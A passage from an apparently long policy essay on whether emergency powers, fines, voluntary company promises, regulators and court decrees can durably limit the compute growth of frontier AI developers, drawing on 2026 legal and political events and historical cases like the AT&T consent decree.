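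AI chips could plausibly meet that test. If the government used priority orders to take a quarter of the chips the hypothetical firm had planned to buy, the firm's stock would grow 54% that year instead of 78%. But the government would own and presumably run the chips it took, so total compute would be the same as without the orders.

Using the Act to keep chips idle or stop a training run would be harder. The same reader argued that Congress wrote the allocation power to increase production, and that courts would distrust an attempt to use it to restrict production. Presidents mostly use the Act to expand supply. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The original Act also allowed the government to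 requisition property, a power that could have covered chips, but Congress let it expire in 1953.

The government has used the Act to gather information quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on it to require developers to start reporting large training runs within 90 days.

But Congress has to renew the Act regularly. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that it lapsed for most of a year in 1990 and 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. Congress then extended it to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The refinery announcement came eight days after that date, which suggests at least some of the Act's funding remained available.

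The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is broader but requires a foreign connection. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States, and can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. This could cover chips imported from Taiwan or a foreign fund's investment in a developer. The law is poorly suited to restricting an American company that trains a model at home on chips it already owns.

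In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs, so a president can't use it to tax imported chips. Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress when a president claims a power of great economic importance. They saw no exception for emergency laws. The other three relied on ordinary reading of the text, so the part of the opinion applying the doctrine doesn't bind lower courts, but it would encourage a developer to sue.

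The ruling did not restrict quotas or bans. The dissent said nobody disputed that IEEPA allows them, according to The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*. A president may therefore have more power to ban chip imports than to put a 10% tax on them. A ban would slow every developer that depends on imported chips, at enormous cost to the rest of the economy.

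Some of the tariffs had been in force for about a year when the Court struck them down. An unlawful emergency order could restrict developers for about as long if judges left it in place during appeals, but judges could also suspend it within days.

### When paying the fine is cheaper

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

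The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet at more than €9 billion. Because the 3% applies to the previous year's turnover, it is a smaller share of current revenue for companies that grow quickly. If the hypothetical firm's revenue had grown 78% to reach $140 billion, the maximum fine would be $2.4 billion, or 1.7% of its current revenue. For a company that had tripled its revenue, it would be 1%.

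A developer that cares only about money will break a rule if obeying costs more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Most duties under SB 53 and the AI Act are cheap enough that obeying makes sense. Publishing a safety report costs far less than the bad publicity from refusing.

By contrast, withholding a model that brings in a fifth of the hypothetical firm's revenue would cost it $28 billion a year in sales. The maximum European fine equals about a month of those sales, and California's equals less than 20 minutes. If the firm sees only an even chance of being fined, the expected European fine equals about two weeks of sales.

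A fine of this size would do very little to enforce a ceiling on chips. Suppose the firm has reached a ceiling of $400 billion, four times its present stock. Another year of growth would add $312 billion of chips. Those chips would earn about $243 billion a year in profit, while a fine of 3% of the firm's $560 billion revenue would be $17 billion.

The Commission can take a model off the European market, which is a stronger sanction than the fine, but it needs enough staff to do so. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the largest models as small and cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people by 2030.

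### Why cheap promises become expensive

Economists have studied why people who sincerely make a promise later want to break it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a well-known example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government wants people not to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build flood defences there. If people build there anyway, the government will want to protect them. People who expect this will ignore the announcement, even if the government means it.

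AI developers face a similar problem. They make promises partly to win goodwill from staff, regulators and the public. They get much of that goodwill at once, but the cost comes later and grows with the company. Suppose keeping a promise costs the hypothetical firm $1 billion this year, while breaking it would cost $10 billion in damages and lost trust. If the cost of keeping it grows 78% a year and the cost of breaking it stays the same, breaking it becomes cheaper after four years. The windfall clause is an extreme case, because it looks cheap at signing but could later cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

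In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing that this would achieve little if its competitors carried on. That argument may well be right, but it also applied in 2023, when Anthropic was much further from having to pause.

Outside inspection can weaken in the same way. Two readers of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it once an audit threatened to delay training. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares Amodei's November proposal for evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervision. Banks can't narrow their examiners' access in this way, because it is set by law.

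A promise lasts longer if the penalty for breaking it grows with the company, or if the company hands something over at the start. A developer that has given away 5% of its shares can't easily take them back. The same method could work for compute if a developer gave an outside body control over some of its chips, but no leading developer has done so.

### Who can release the firm

A company's board can usually vote to drop a voluntary promise. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research depends on its board and managers, who would be under the most pressure to end it if a competitor were about to overtake them. Parekh notes that OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on capability names no enforcer.

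A contract partner can enforce a limit on the company, but it can also agree to drop the limit in exchange for something else. The ceiling on Microsoft's training and the caps on OpenAI investors' returns both ended this way. A partner is most likely to keep enforcing a limit if it would lose more from the company's growth than the company could afford to pay it.

A regulator doesn't need the company's money, but its leaders change, and new leaders can drop its rules. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply. Agencies may also exempt companies one at a time, which attracts little attention.

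A legislature is the hardest to persuade. Passing or repealing an American law takes both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house without it, so a limit set by law would be slow to pass and hard to repeal. A president who can impose an emergency order in a day can withdraw it just as quickly. A temporary order that gives Congress time to pass a law might work best, but the order's supporters would have to find a legal basis for it.

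### Elections, state laws and delays in Europe

The more a limit costs companies, the more they gain from spending money to remove it. In the 2026 US elections, AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day, more than twice that total.

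The industry was divided. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

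The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest general election races also lost, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

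The spending therefore seems to have had little effect in 2026, but that is weak evidence about what would happen under a binding limit. A 20% charge on the hypothetical firm's profit would cost it $15.6 billion in the first year, about 200 times what all these super PACs spent. A company facing that charge could afford far more lobbying, though voters who dislike data centres might punish politicians who accepted its help.

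Opponents have also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, Republican lawmakers tried again to block states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

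No federal law had overridden state AI laws by the end of November, but Colorado had already replaced its AI Act under pressure in May 2026, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

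States may now gain more room to regulate AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Representative Trahan wants the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum that states can exceed. As introduced, the bill would instead stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties don't limit a developer's chips, so a state could apparently still cap computing power. Amodei also wants a federal minimum, but as Parekh notes, the president would still have to sign the law.

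In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone parts of the EU's AI law, with 423 votes for, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) announcement. Rules for high-risk uses will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside products in August 2028. The hypothetical firm would more than double its chips during the 16-month delay to the first set of rules. But Parliament did not postpone the duties for large general-purpose models, and the Commission gained its power to fine their developers on time.

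### Limits that held

The best-known limit that lasted is the 1956 consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces) between the Justice Department and AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone system. The department had sued in 1949 to make AT&T sell Western Electric, its equipment maker. AT&T kept Western Electric, but agreed to limit itself to regulated communications and to license its existing patents, mostly without charge. The decree barred it from selling computers to the public, even though its researchers had invented the transistor.

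The restriction lasted more than 25 years. AT&T had good reason to obey, because the decree left it with a profitable telephone monopoly. Violations would have been easy to spot, since a company can't sell computers in secret, and computer makers would have complained quickly. AT&T also couldn't lift the restriction on its own. When it wanted to enter computing, it needed the agreement of the Justice Department and a court. The restriction ended under a 1982 settlement that required AT&T to give up its local telephone companies.

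A limit on the largest American meatpackers lasted even longer. In 1920 they agreed to a decree that barred them from selling groceries. Two of them later asked to be released from it, and wholesale grocers joined the case to oppose them. The Supreme Court refused the request in *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932), partly because the companies were still large enough to crush smaller sellers. The decree remained in force until 1981.

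Outsiders with something to lose defended both limits. An AI limit might last longer if the law let competitors or customers sue to enforce it. A ban on entering a certain business would also be easier to check than a rule on the share of chips a developer uses for research, because auditors may misjudge that share by several percentage points.

But AT&T's case took seven years to settle, and the hypothetical firm's stock of chips would grow 58-fold in that time. AT&T was growing much more slowly, so the decree still applied to roughly the same company. The decree also didn't restrict AT&T's investment in telephones. Regulators let the company earn a set return on its capital, and the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued in 1962 that this kind of regulation gave firms a reason to buy more equipment than they needed.
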